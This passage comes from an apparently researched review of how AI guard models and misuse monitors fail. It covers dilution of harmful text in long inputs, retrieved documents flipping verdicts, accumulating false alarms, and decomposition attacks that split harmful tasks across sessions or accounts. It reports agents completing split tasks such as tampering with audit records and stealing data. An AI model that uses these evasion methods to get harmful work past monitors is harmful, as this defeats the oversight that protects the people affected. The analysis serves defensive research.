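Encyclopedia articles don't resemble chat, so Chen and colleagues repeated the test with other filler, including real chatbot conversations from the WildChat collection. With 800 passages and six guards, average recall fell from 69% at 256 words to 44% at 2,048 and 27% at 32,768. It also fell with computer code and Chinese Wikipedia, so the decline isn't limited to English encyclopedia text.

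Even with WildChat filler, these inputs differed from a real attack in two ways. The harmful passage did not develop from the surrounding conversation, whereas in gradual escalation the earlier turns are part of the evidence. The guards also received the text as one long prompt or reply. In a live chat, a guard usually receives separate turns labelled by speaker, and Llama Guard 4's instructions limit its assessment to the last one. Both differences could make real conversations easier to classify. In the main test, filler on the same subject as the harmful passage raised recall by 2 to 4 points.

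The newest message's position at the end of the transcript may also help a guard detect harm in it. Guards found harmful text more often at the beginning or end of the input than in the middle, by as much as 31 points for prompts of 16,384 words. But at 32,768 words, recall for prompts with the harmful text at the very end dropped from 55% to 31%. Ghorbanpour and Fraser also found that Llama 3 did worst when the harmful sentences were near the end. Operators would have to test a guard on their own chats to know whether dilution affects the latest message.

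### One harmless document can change a verdict

Many chatbots look up documents and add them to the user's question before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a guard model sees these documents too. It paired each of 6,795 harmful questions with five harmless Wikipedia passages, and used three versions of Llama Guard and two general OpenAI models as guards.

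Adding the passages changed 10.9% of verdicts on prompts and 8.4% of verdicts on replies. All the prompts were harmful, and 72% of the changed verdicts on them went from "unsafe" to "safe". Llama Guard 4 was the least stable on prompts. It changed 24% of its verdicts, and about nine in ten of those changes were for the worse. For replies, the researchers checked 150 changes by hand and found that 64% replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one.

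Adding harmless documents made the guards more lenient on both harmful and harmless questions. The 72% alone doesn't prove this, because a guard that correctly flags most harmful questions has few "safe" verdicts that could change. The better evidence comes from 1,569 harmless questions that sound dangerous. About 14% of the verdicts on these changed, and two thirds of the changes corrected a false alarm.

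Dilution can't fully explain this, because ten documents should then do much more damage than one, and most of the effect appeared with the first. For one of the OpenAI models, the share of verdicts on replies that changed rose only from 12.4% with one document to 15.5% with eight. She and colleagues suggest that guards may associate informational writing with safe content, or may default to "safe" when the input is complicated. Some of the early loss of recall in *LongGuard* could have the same cause, since its main filler was also Wikipedia text.

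Telling the guards to ignore the documents only slightly reduced the number of changed verdicts. For most guards, a larger share of the remaining changes to prompt verdicts were mistakes. More reasoning helped the larger OpenAI model by about half a point on prompts and 1.5 points on replies.

Long inputs can make a monitor too suspicious of harmless behavior as well as too lenient. *Paranoid Monitors* reports that, on records of AI agents making bank transfers, standard monitors gave harmless records higher suspicion scores than malicious ones beyond 30,000 tokens. An operator therefore can't correct for length just by lowering the threshold on long inputs.

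### How false alarms add up

A filter that checks every message has many chances to wrongly flag a harmless conversation. If its errors are independent, false alarms add up in the same way as an attacker's repeated attempts: with a false-positive rate of $p$, the chance of at least one in $n$ messages is $1-(1-p)^n$. With $p = 1\%$, a harmless conversation of 20 messages has an 18% chance of being flagged. To keep that chance at 1%, the filter needs a rate per message of

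$$p = 1 - 0.99^{1/20} \approx 0.05\%.$$

This is one twentieth of the original rate. An operator could reach it by raising the threshold, at the cost of recall.

Some guard models have false-positive rates above 1%. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) gives rates of 1.4%, 3.1% and 5.0% for the first three versions of Llama Guard on ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts. If errors were independent across messages, these guards would flag 25%, 47% and 64% of harmless 20-message conversations.

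Errors within a conversation are seldom independent, because its messages share a subject and a writer. Suppose that one conversation in ten is about medicine and the filter wrongly flags 10% of its messages, but never flags a message in the other nine. The average rate per message is still 1%. The chance that a random 20-message conversation contains a false alarm is now

$$0.1 \times (1 - 0.9^{20}) \approx 8.8\%.$$

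In the medical example, correlation halves the number of harmless conversations flagged, but all the flagged ones are medical, and 88% of medical conversations get a flag. Correlation also makes waiting for a second flag before acting less effective. With independent errors, that rule would cut the share of conversations flagged from 18% to 1.7%. In the medical example, it would cut the share only from 8.8% to 6.1%, because a conversation with one false alarm is likely to have another.

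False alarms accumulate when guards check a long text in chunks. Chen and colleagues' six guards flagged 14% of harmless texts when the text was a single chunk of 256 words, and 75% when it was 32,768 words cut into 512 chunks. If each chunk had carried an independent 14% risk, the guards would have flagged 46% of texts with four chunks and nearly all texts with 64. They actually flagged about 21% with four chunks and between 35% and 44% with 64, partly because most chunks contained only Wikipedia text that guards had already passed, so each added less risk than the original harmless prompt or reply.

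A filter that gives one verdict on the whole conversation doesn't get a new chance to flag it wrongly with every message. Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026), in *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, trained a model that judges a conversation and also marks the user's suspicious turns. On harmless conversations about sensitive subjects, it marked 731 of 3,683 user turns, or 19.8%. Its verdict on the whole conversation was wrong for 20.4% of 587 conversations. An operator who instead flagged every conversation with a marked turn would have flagged 73% of harmless six-turn conversations, assuming a 19.8% error rate per turn and independent errors.

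A filter that gives one verdict per conversation can still be badly calibrated. Mishra and colleagues set a threshold for whole conversations on one dataset, then applied it to 120 harmless chats from elsewhere, and it flagged all of them. Their trained detector flagged between 11.6% and 20% of about 1,000 harmless chats. If a filter judges the conversation again after every turn, false alarms can still accumulate, although more slowly, because each input largely repeats the one before it.

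### Reading the history again at every turn

Suppose each exchange adds 200 tokens and a guard rereads the conversation after every one. Over 20 exchanges it processes

$$200 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 20) = 42{,}000$$

tokens to check a conversation of 4,000.

Caching reduces the total to 4,000 tokens, but the stored calculations take up about 128 kilobytes of memory per token for a model built like Llama 3 8B, or roughly half a gigabyte for this conversation. Caching also works only while the beginning of the input stays the same, so a guard that drops the oldest turn each time has to recalculate most of the remaining turns.

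*Defensive M2S* (Kim, 2026) compresses each conversation into a list of the user's messages, leaving out the chatbot's replies, and trains guard models on that list. This cut the average input for Qwen3Guard from 3,231 tokens to 173. It also reduces the compute needed for training, because the usual method has to generate replies and then process every shorter version of each conversation. Kim calculates that the usual method takes 82,000 tokens for a 20-turn conversation, compared with 2,000 for the user's messages alone.

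The effect on recall depended heavily on the guard and on how the list was formatted:

| Guard model | Full conversation | List with hyphens | List with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 54.9% | 93.8% | 33.6% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | 99.0% | 67.6% | 87.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 75.1% | 24.1% | 24.5% |

Kim presents Qwen3Guard's improvement as evidence that compression can help detection. But recall was 60 points lower when the same messages were marked with numbers instead of hyphens, which suggests that the model had not learned to read compressed conversations reliably. Kim also reports no false-positive rate for this test, so Qwen3Guard may have reached 93.8% recall by flagging nearly everything.

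A filter that leaves out the chatbot's replies can also miss violations in them. When the film website's chatbot answers "Yes, the second one", the user's messages don't show that the chatbot has given away the ending. Kim acknowledges that the method may miss a chatbot beginning to comply with a harmful request.

A running summary can include both sides of the conversation without growing. DeepContext keeps its summary in a memory of about 6,000 numbers, or roughly 12 kilobytes. The monitor proposed in *Paranoid Monitors* first writes a neutral record of events, then judges that record separately. Rereading either kind of summary takes little compute, but details left out because they looked unimportant at the time can't be recovered from it.

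### Delay

A check adds noticeable delay if the chatbot has to wait for it. Corll puts the delay from adding a language-model classifier at 100 to 500 milliseconds per request. Albrethsen and colleagues measured less for some guards on a fast graphics card:

| Filter | Average delay per turn |
|---|---|
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 4 ms |
| DeepContext | 19 ms |
| Llama Guard 4 | 43 ms |
| Qwen3Guard | 64 ms |
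| Granite Guardian | 125 ms |
| Three commercial cloud services | 77 to 235 ms |
| GPT-5 nano | 317 ms |

The figures for the cloud services and GPT-5 nano include the time spent sending the text over the internet. The Granite Guardian figure is uncertain because it appears as 1,430 milliseconds elsewhere in the same paper. Most of the test conversations were short, so the table is weak evidence of how long a filter would take to read a 30,000-word transcript. An operator can reduce the average delay by screening first with a classifier or probe that takes little compute, but conversations that need a closer look will still take longer.

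### Privacy

A chatbot needs the earlier messages to give a sensible answer, so a filter on the same servers can read them without collecting anything new. But if an outside company runs the filter and scores each message in isolation, the operator sends it each message once. If the filter needs the full history after each of 20 exchanges, the operator sends the first exchange 20 times, and the company receives a connected account of what the person said instead of separate messages.

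When people review flagged conversations, false alarms expose harmless ones to them as well. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages, with each error independent of the others, a service with a million harmless 20-message chats a day would send about 182,000 transcripts for review. If errors cluster by subject, as in the medical example, reviewers would see fewer transcripts, but these would include many of the most private ones. Showing reviewers only the flagged message would expose less, but they would have to judge it without the context that might explain it.

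Albrethsen and colleagues suggest that companies could audit DeepContext's numerical memory instead of storing large text logs. Companies would then keep less readable text, but the numbers may still reveal personal information, and a reviewer could not use them to check whether an alarm was justified. Deleting transcripts soon after each chat protects users more, but it leaves the filter with no earlier chats for comparison when the same person starts a new conversation.

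## Harmful tasks split across separate requests

The filters in the last two sections had access to the whole conversation. A student who wants the tutoring chatbot to do the homework can get around them by opening a new chat for each hint. Each transcript then contains one acceptable question and answer, and the complete solution exists only in the student's notes.

A decomposition attack splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless, possibly in separate sessions. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define it for a harmful goal $h$ and requests $q_1, \dots, q_k$ with two conditions:

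$$\{q_1, \dots, q_k\} \models h \quad \text{but} \quad q_i \not\models h \ \text{ for every } i.$$

The symbol $\models$ means that the requests on its left are enough to achieve the goal. An attacker who escalates gradually within one conversation eventually makes a request that looks harmful to anyone who has read the earlier turns, but a decomposition attack may contain no such request.

The parts may also have little in common. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical person who plans to sell fake concert tickets and asks about the security features of tickets, printing images at home, photos for online listings, and resale sites. Many people ask about each of these for ordinary reasons. Even a perfect classifier couldn't pick out the harmful case from the words alone, as with the chatbot's answer "Yes, the second one".

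Reading the whole transcript doesn't help if each question comes in a separate conversation $C_i$. In the earlier notation, $F(C_i)$ is low for every $i$, and only $F(C_1 \cup \dots \cup C_k)$ would be high. To compute that, a service needs a stateful monitor, which keeps information from earlier messages and uses it to judge later ones. It also has to work out which stored messages belong together.

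### How much splitting helps an attacker

In November 2025 Anthropic reported disrupting an espionage campaign whose operators used Claude for cyberattacks. According to *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025), the operators split their intrusions into many requests that each seemed plausible alone, and carried context between sessions. Anthropic stopped them partly by banning their accounts. The case shows that real attackers split tasks. Anthropic's report doesn't specify how the operators spread their work across the accounts, so it's unclear how hard their activity was to link across accounts.

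Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, measured the effect with DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks for AI agents, which are language models that operate software. The tasks include tampering with audit records and stealing data. A language model split each task into about six subtasks, and the researchers cleared the agent's conversation history between subtasks. Six of the seven agents refused 88% to 96% of the tasks when given them whole. When the tasks were split, these six refused at least one subtask in only 6% to 17% of them. They fully completed at most 3% of the whole tasks and 43% to 68% of the split ones. Split tasks usually failed because the agent made a mistake while operating the software.

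*Magnet* (2026) compared requests delivered in one message, over several turns, and across separate sessions. It found that using separate sessions raised the success rate for some models but made no meaningful difference for others.

An attacker also gains little from a guarded model unless it knows more than a model they can run themselves. Brown and colleagues tested this on 50 multiple-choice biology questions, chosen because safety-trained models refused them and weak models usually got them wrong. A small open model split each question, sent the parts to a stronger model, and used the replies to choose an answer. With GPT-5 as the stronger model, this method gave the right answer 51% of the time. Asking GPT-5 directly gave the right answer 1% of the time, and the best ordinary jailbreak (an attempt to talk a model out of its safety rules) did so 19% of the time.

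The rise from 1% to 51% overstates GPT-5's contribution. GPT-5 scored so low on direct questions because it refused them, and an attacker could have scored higher by guessing. The small model scored about 30% when it answered the parts itself, so GPT-5 added roughly 20 points. Qwen3-235B, a much larger open model, scored 73% both with and without GPT-5's help.

### What a filter sees in one part

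Kothamasu and colleagues gave each DecompBench subtask to three guard models, without the task it came from, to check that it was harmless alone. Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard and Granite Guardian labelled between 96.5% and 97.3% of the subtasks harmless. Most of these labels were correct, and human labels for a sample of 150 agreed with the guards at least 94% of the time. A guard model can therefore judge almost every message correctly and still let the attack through.

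The flags on the remaining 3% of requests are not much use either. If each request had an independent 3% chance of being flagged, the guard would catch about 17% of six-part attacks, but a guard that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless messages would flag the same share of harmless users over six messages.

Brown and colleagues found slightly more signal in the individual parts. They took one set of questions that leading models answer and another that those models refuse, split each question into parts, and tested whether Llama Guard 3 could distinguish parts from the two sets. Its AUC was 0.60 for parts and 0.71 for jailbreak prompts based on the same two sets. Training it on a fifth of the prompts raised the AUC to 0.76 for parts and 0.89 for jailbreaks.

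The same program wrote the training and test prompts, so the trained scores reflect favourable conditions. A real attacker may split tasks differently. An AUC of 0.76 is too low for blocking requests one by one, but such scores could help a monitor choose which requests to examine together.

### Judging one user's requests together

A service that requires an account can keep a history for each user. The simplest monitor rereads the latest requests, perhaps 30, whenever a new one arrives. This works when many of those requests are harmful, but an attacker who also uses the chatbot for ordinary purposes will push the harmful ones out of the set it rereads.

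Brown and colleagues' user-level buffer selects requests by suspicion instead of by age:

1. The specially trained version of Llama Guard 3 scores each request from its own text.
2. The monitor keeps the user's 30 highest-scoring requests, from whichever session they came.
3. When a new request arrives, a language model reads the stored ones in order of suspicion and decides whether this user is pursuing something harmful.
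4. If it decides that they are, the service refuses the user's later requests.

The language model in the third step can find a connection that the scores miss. This requires only one extra model call per request, however long the history is. The buffer raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained Llama Guard 3 as the judge, and from 0.71 to 0.86 with the larger Llama 3 70B, so the improvement depends heavily on the judge's ability.

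The weak point is the scoring in the first step. Suppose a user has sent 400 requests, four of which belong to an attack. A simple window of the last 30 requests would contain 0.3 of those four on average. If the scores have an AUC of 0.76 and follow two bell curves of equal width, about a third of the harmful requests reach the top 30. That is more than the simple window would catch, but the judge still has only one or two parts of the attack to connect, among nearly 30 harmless requests that also scored high.

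Brown and colleagues' results for users who mix in many harmless requests are correspondingly poor. The table shows the share of flags that were wrong when the threshold was low enough to catch 90% of the harmful cases:

| Harmful share of an attacker's requests | Wrong flags, single requests | Wrong flags, buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 84% | 81% |
| 1 in 100 | 98.5% | 87% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.7% | 86% |
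| 1 in 4,000 | Over 99.9% | 83% |

It is a bad sign that the buffer's precision stays about the same as harmful requests become rarer, although Brown and colleagues conclude from this that the buffer dramatically outperforms the single-request filter. They describe histories of at most 400 requests, so if one request in 4,000 is harmful, fewer than one attacker in ten would have sent any harmful request. No monitor could catch 90% of these attackers without flagging almost everyone. The buffer's 17% precision probably just reflects the share of attackers in the sample. The single-request filter's results look worse mainly because they seem to be based on counts of requests, very few of which were harmful, while the buffer's are based on counts of users.

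### When the alarm should come

Even a monitor with the complete history has to detect when the parts add up to something harmful. Pramod and colleagues studied this in October 2026 with transcripts of AI agents carrying out split tasks. Each transcript contained all the parts of a task, so the monitors didn't have to link parts across transcripts.

For each harmful transcript, the researchers marked a harm window:

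$$W = [E,\, O_{\text{exec}}].$$

$E$ is the agent's first commitment to do anything harmful, and $O_{\text{exec}}$ is the action that achieves the overall goal. A monitor gets credit for timing only if its first flag falls in the window from $E$ to $O_{\text{exec}}$, because an earlier flag interrupts an agent that has not yet agreed to do anything wrong and a later one is too late to prevent the harm. In one 72-message transcript, this window runs from message 25 to message 68.

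The researchers allowed each monitor to flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts. These are the results for monitors based on Google's Gemma 4:

| What the monitor does | Harmful transcripts flagged | First flag inside the window |
|---|---|---|
| Rates the agent's latest message alone | 78% | 33% |
| Reads the full history and rates every message | 96% | 17% |
| Reads the full history and rates only the agent's actions | 94% | 43% |
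| Quotes the suspicious passages, then rates the quotes | 93% | 50% |

Giving a monitor the full history raised recall from 78% to 96% but halved the share of correctly timed flags. Nearly all the mistimed flags came early. Pramod and colleagues read a sample of 21 and found that the monitors had often reacted to preparatory steps that did no direct harm.

Part of the fall comes from the scoring rule. The window opens when the agent agrees to do something harmful, but a monitor that rates every message can flag the user's request one message earlier. That flag earns no credit, although it would be useful to a service trying to prevent the harm. Once the researchers adjusted for this, the monitor did about as well as the one that rated only the agent's actions. Allowing flags up to four messages early raised the timing scores of five monitors by 14 to 27 percentage points.

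Flagging early can still cause false alarms, because a request can sound dangerous without leading to harm. Pramod and colleagues also created versions of the transcripts in which the agent refused at its first opportunity to do harm. With most of the models tested, monitors that rated only the agent's actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of these versions. The timing scores are also too high, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the test data, separately for each column. Thresholds chosen on other data lowered the scores by about 12 points on average.

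Attacks split across separate sessions would be much harder to detect than these. A monitor that saw only the agent's latest message caught 78% of the harmful transcripts, so the agents often did something visibly harmful before the last part of the task. In an attack that fits the strict definition, no single message would reveal that much.

### Linking requests without accounts

Many services can't reliably tie a history of requests to one user, because people use chatbots without logging in and an attacker can open several accounts. In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore assume that a service sees one anonymous stream of requests and has to link related requests by their content.

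Ordinary text similarity isn't enough, because questions about ticket security and home printing look unrelated. TwinGate trains a small network to turn each request into an embedding, $z$, that reflects its likely purpose. During training, the network learns from many harmful goals that other models have split into parts. For a harmful part $i$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|} \sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{e^{z_i \cdot z_p / \tau}}{\sum_{j \neq i} e^{z_i \cdot z_j / \tau}}.$$

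$P(i)$ contains the other parts of the same goal, $z_i \cdot z_p$ is large when two requests lie close together, and $\tau$ is a constant that controls how sensitive the loss is to differences. To lower the loss, the network must move parts of the same harmful goal together and push everything else away. Harmless requests appear only in the denominator, so the network never pulls them into groups. When the researchers grouped harmless requests in the same way, detection became much worse. The training set also contains each harmful goal in its original, unsplit form, which gives otherwise unrelated parts a common point to move towards.

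TwinGate handles a new request in three steps:

1. A second network, a general language encoder that has not had this special training, looks for an earlier request with nearly the same literal meaning. If it finds one, TwinGate repeats the earlier decision.
2. If it finds none, the specially trained network looks for the earlier request with the closest purpose. If the two are closer than a set threshold, TwinGate blocks the new one.
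3. TwinGate allows anything else, and stores both networks' embeddings with the decision.

Copying earlier decisions prevents a harmless question from triggering the purpose check just because many people have asked it, but it also repeats any mistakes in those decisions.

TwinGate had a recall of more than 76% on harmful goals absent from its training data, with a false-positive rate below 0.2%. A monitor that read a fixed window of recent requests reached similar recall but wrongly flagged more than 10% of harmless requests. Llama Guard 3 caught far fewer attacks than TwinGate at the same false-positive rate. In the researchers' tests, an automated attacker with access to TwinGate's internal workings evaded it 18% of the time.

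Recall here is the share of attacks in which TwinGate blocked at least one part. TwinGate can't recognise the first part, because nothing related has arrived yet. In a test with one attack per goal, the first block came at position 2.65 on average, so the attacker had already received between one and two answers. Requiring two similar earlier requests before blocking raised the average position to 3.40 and lowered recall from 77% to 73%. Whether a late block prevents the harm depends on which part is missing and whether the attacker can get it elsewhere.

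At a false-positive rate of 0.2%, a service with 100 million harmless requests a day would block up to 200,000 of them. The rate also depends on who the harmless users are. In the test, most harmless requests came from general collections of instructions, and the researchers had removed any that Llama Guard classified as unsafe. This left out requests from many of the people a purpose-based monitor is most likely to confuse with attackers, such as locksmiths and security researchers.

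Liao and colleagues tested this kind of confusion. Their system finds the stored requests whose purpose seems closest to the new one, then gives the whole group to a language model to judge. When they hid the parts of each task among 50,000 real chatbot queries, the closest match came from the same task 96% of the time. The figure fell much further, to 77%, when they added five similar-sounding requests with a different goal for each query. With these and some competing tasks added, the five systems they compared found the right match for only 51% to 62% of the harmful queries.

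A filter can link the right requests and still misjudge them. Liao and colleagues also gave four language models five other parts known to come from the same task. The models recognised between 62% and 78% of the harmful tasks, compared with 59% to 77% when the researchers' own system chose the five requests. On this test, at least, judging the group of requests was as much of a problem as finding it.

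### Harmless users who need the same parts

Three accounts that each ask a chatbot for a different piece of code may belong to one attacker who will combine the pieces, or to three programmers who have never met. If the requests, times and account details are identical in both cases, any monitor that relies only on them has to make the same decisions in both. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove this and calculate what a service loses as a result.

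They assume that the service knows exactly what each request is for but can't tell the attacker's request from harmless ones for the same part. The cheapest way to stop a task is to block the part that the fewest harmless people need. Let $D$ be the number of harmless requests that the service would have to block to stop every task in this way, and $B$ the number it is willing to block. If the attacker gets one attempt at each part, the lowest success rate the service can guarantee is

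$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{B}{D}\right).$$

The researchers built 91 harmful programming tasks and collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same parts. Here $D$ is 1,998, so stopping every attack would mean blocking 17.5% of the harmless requests. A service that will block only 1% of them, or 114, can't guarantee an attack success rate below about 94%.

Account age can help if it separates harmless users from attackers. When harmless users keep the same accounts for years and attackers use new ones, a service can withhold sensitive parts from new accounts with little effect on harmless users. This advantage disappears if many harmless users are also new.

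Retries help the attacker further. If part $i$ gets through with probability $r_i$ and the attacker can try each part $R$ times, the chance of obtaining all the parts is

$$\prod_i \left[1 - (1 - r_i)^R\right].$$

If a task is split into four parts and each attempt at a part has an independent 50% chance of passing the filter, an attacker has a 6% chance of getting all four through with one attempt at each, and an 88% chance with up to five. Every block also shows the attacker which requests don't work, while the service never finds out whether it blocked an attacker or a programmer.

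Sun, Zhao and colleagues then tested ten policies, including no defence at all, TwinGate and a version of *Paranoid Monitors*. They required each policy to block at most 1% of the harmless requests for the same parts and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. None of the ten stopped the attacks within these limits. On kinds of task that the defences hadn't seen before, at least 99% of attacks succeeded at the first attempt and all succeeded by the second.

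Bowen Sun led both this study and the one that introduced TwinGate. Their results differ so much mainly because the harmless users differ. Few harmless users in the earlier test wanted what the attackers wanted, whereas the later test included at least ten harmless requests for every part so that a monitor couldn't succeed by recognising unusual topics. Real traffic probably falls between these extremes. Some dangerous tasks need a part that hardly anyone requests for harmless reasons, which makes $D$ small and the attack easy to stop, but a filter that reads single messages could often block that part too. Stateful monitors would help most with parts that are suspicious in combination and that few harmless users request together.

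### Evidence from outside the requests

Sun, Zhao and colleagues conclude that a service needs information or controls beyond the requests. It could make new accounts expensive to create, verify who owns them, or control where people can use the answers, for example by running code only inside its own system. Brown and colleagues add that an attacker who keeps switching accounts has to find new payment and identity details each time, and that the switching may itself look unusual. Verification has the drawbacks described earlier for people who ask sensitive questions, but here it only has to make it harder for one person to pose as several, not reveal anyone's intentions.

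None of this helps if the attacker splits the task among several companies' chatbots. If one company's chatbot answers two parts and a competitor's chatbot answers the other three, neither company sees all five requests, even with perfect records of its own users. The companies would have to share requests or warnings about users. An attacker could also get the most ordinary parts from a search engine or from an open model on their own computer.

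The records create a privacy problem even inside one company. A user-level buffer stores each user's 30 most suspicious-looking requests, and for most people these will be harmless questions about subjects like drugs, illness, sex or crime. An employee or thief who obtained the buffer would find the most sensitive parts of each person's history already selected. TwinGate doesn't need names, but it has to compare each person's requests with everyone else's.

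Some chatbots already use earlier chats to personalise their answers, and Liao and colleagues cite this as evidence that this kind of monitoring is technically feasible. But users who accepted that feature have not necessarily agreed to let the company search their chats for signs of crime. Liao and colleagues list consent, retention and access among the problems a company would have to solve. They describe their system as a way to find cases for closer review, not as a complete defence.

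Deleting records early also lets an attacker wait until the earlier requests are gone before sending the next one. One of TwinGate's graphics cards holds about six million past requests, which is less than an hour and a half of traffic for a service that receives 100 million a day. Sun, Li and colleagues reduced the storage by merging similar old requests. Detection remained almost as good with room for only 25% of the traffic, but fell noticeably at 15% and severely at 10%. In that test, the researchers spaced the parts of each attack as far apart as possible.
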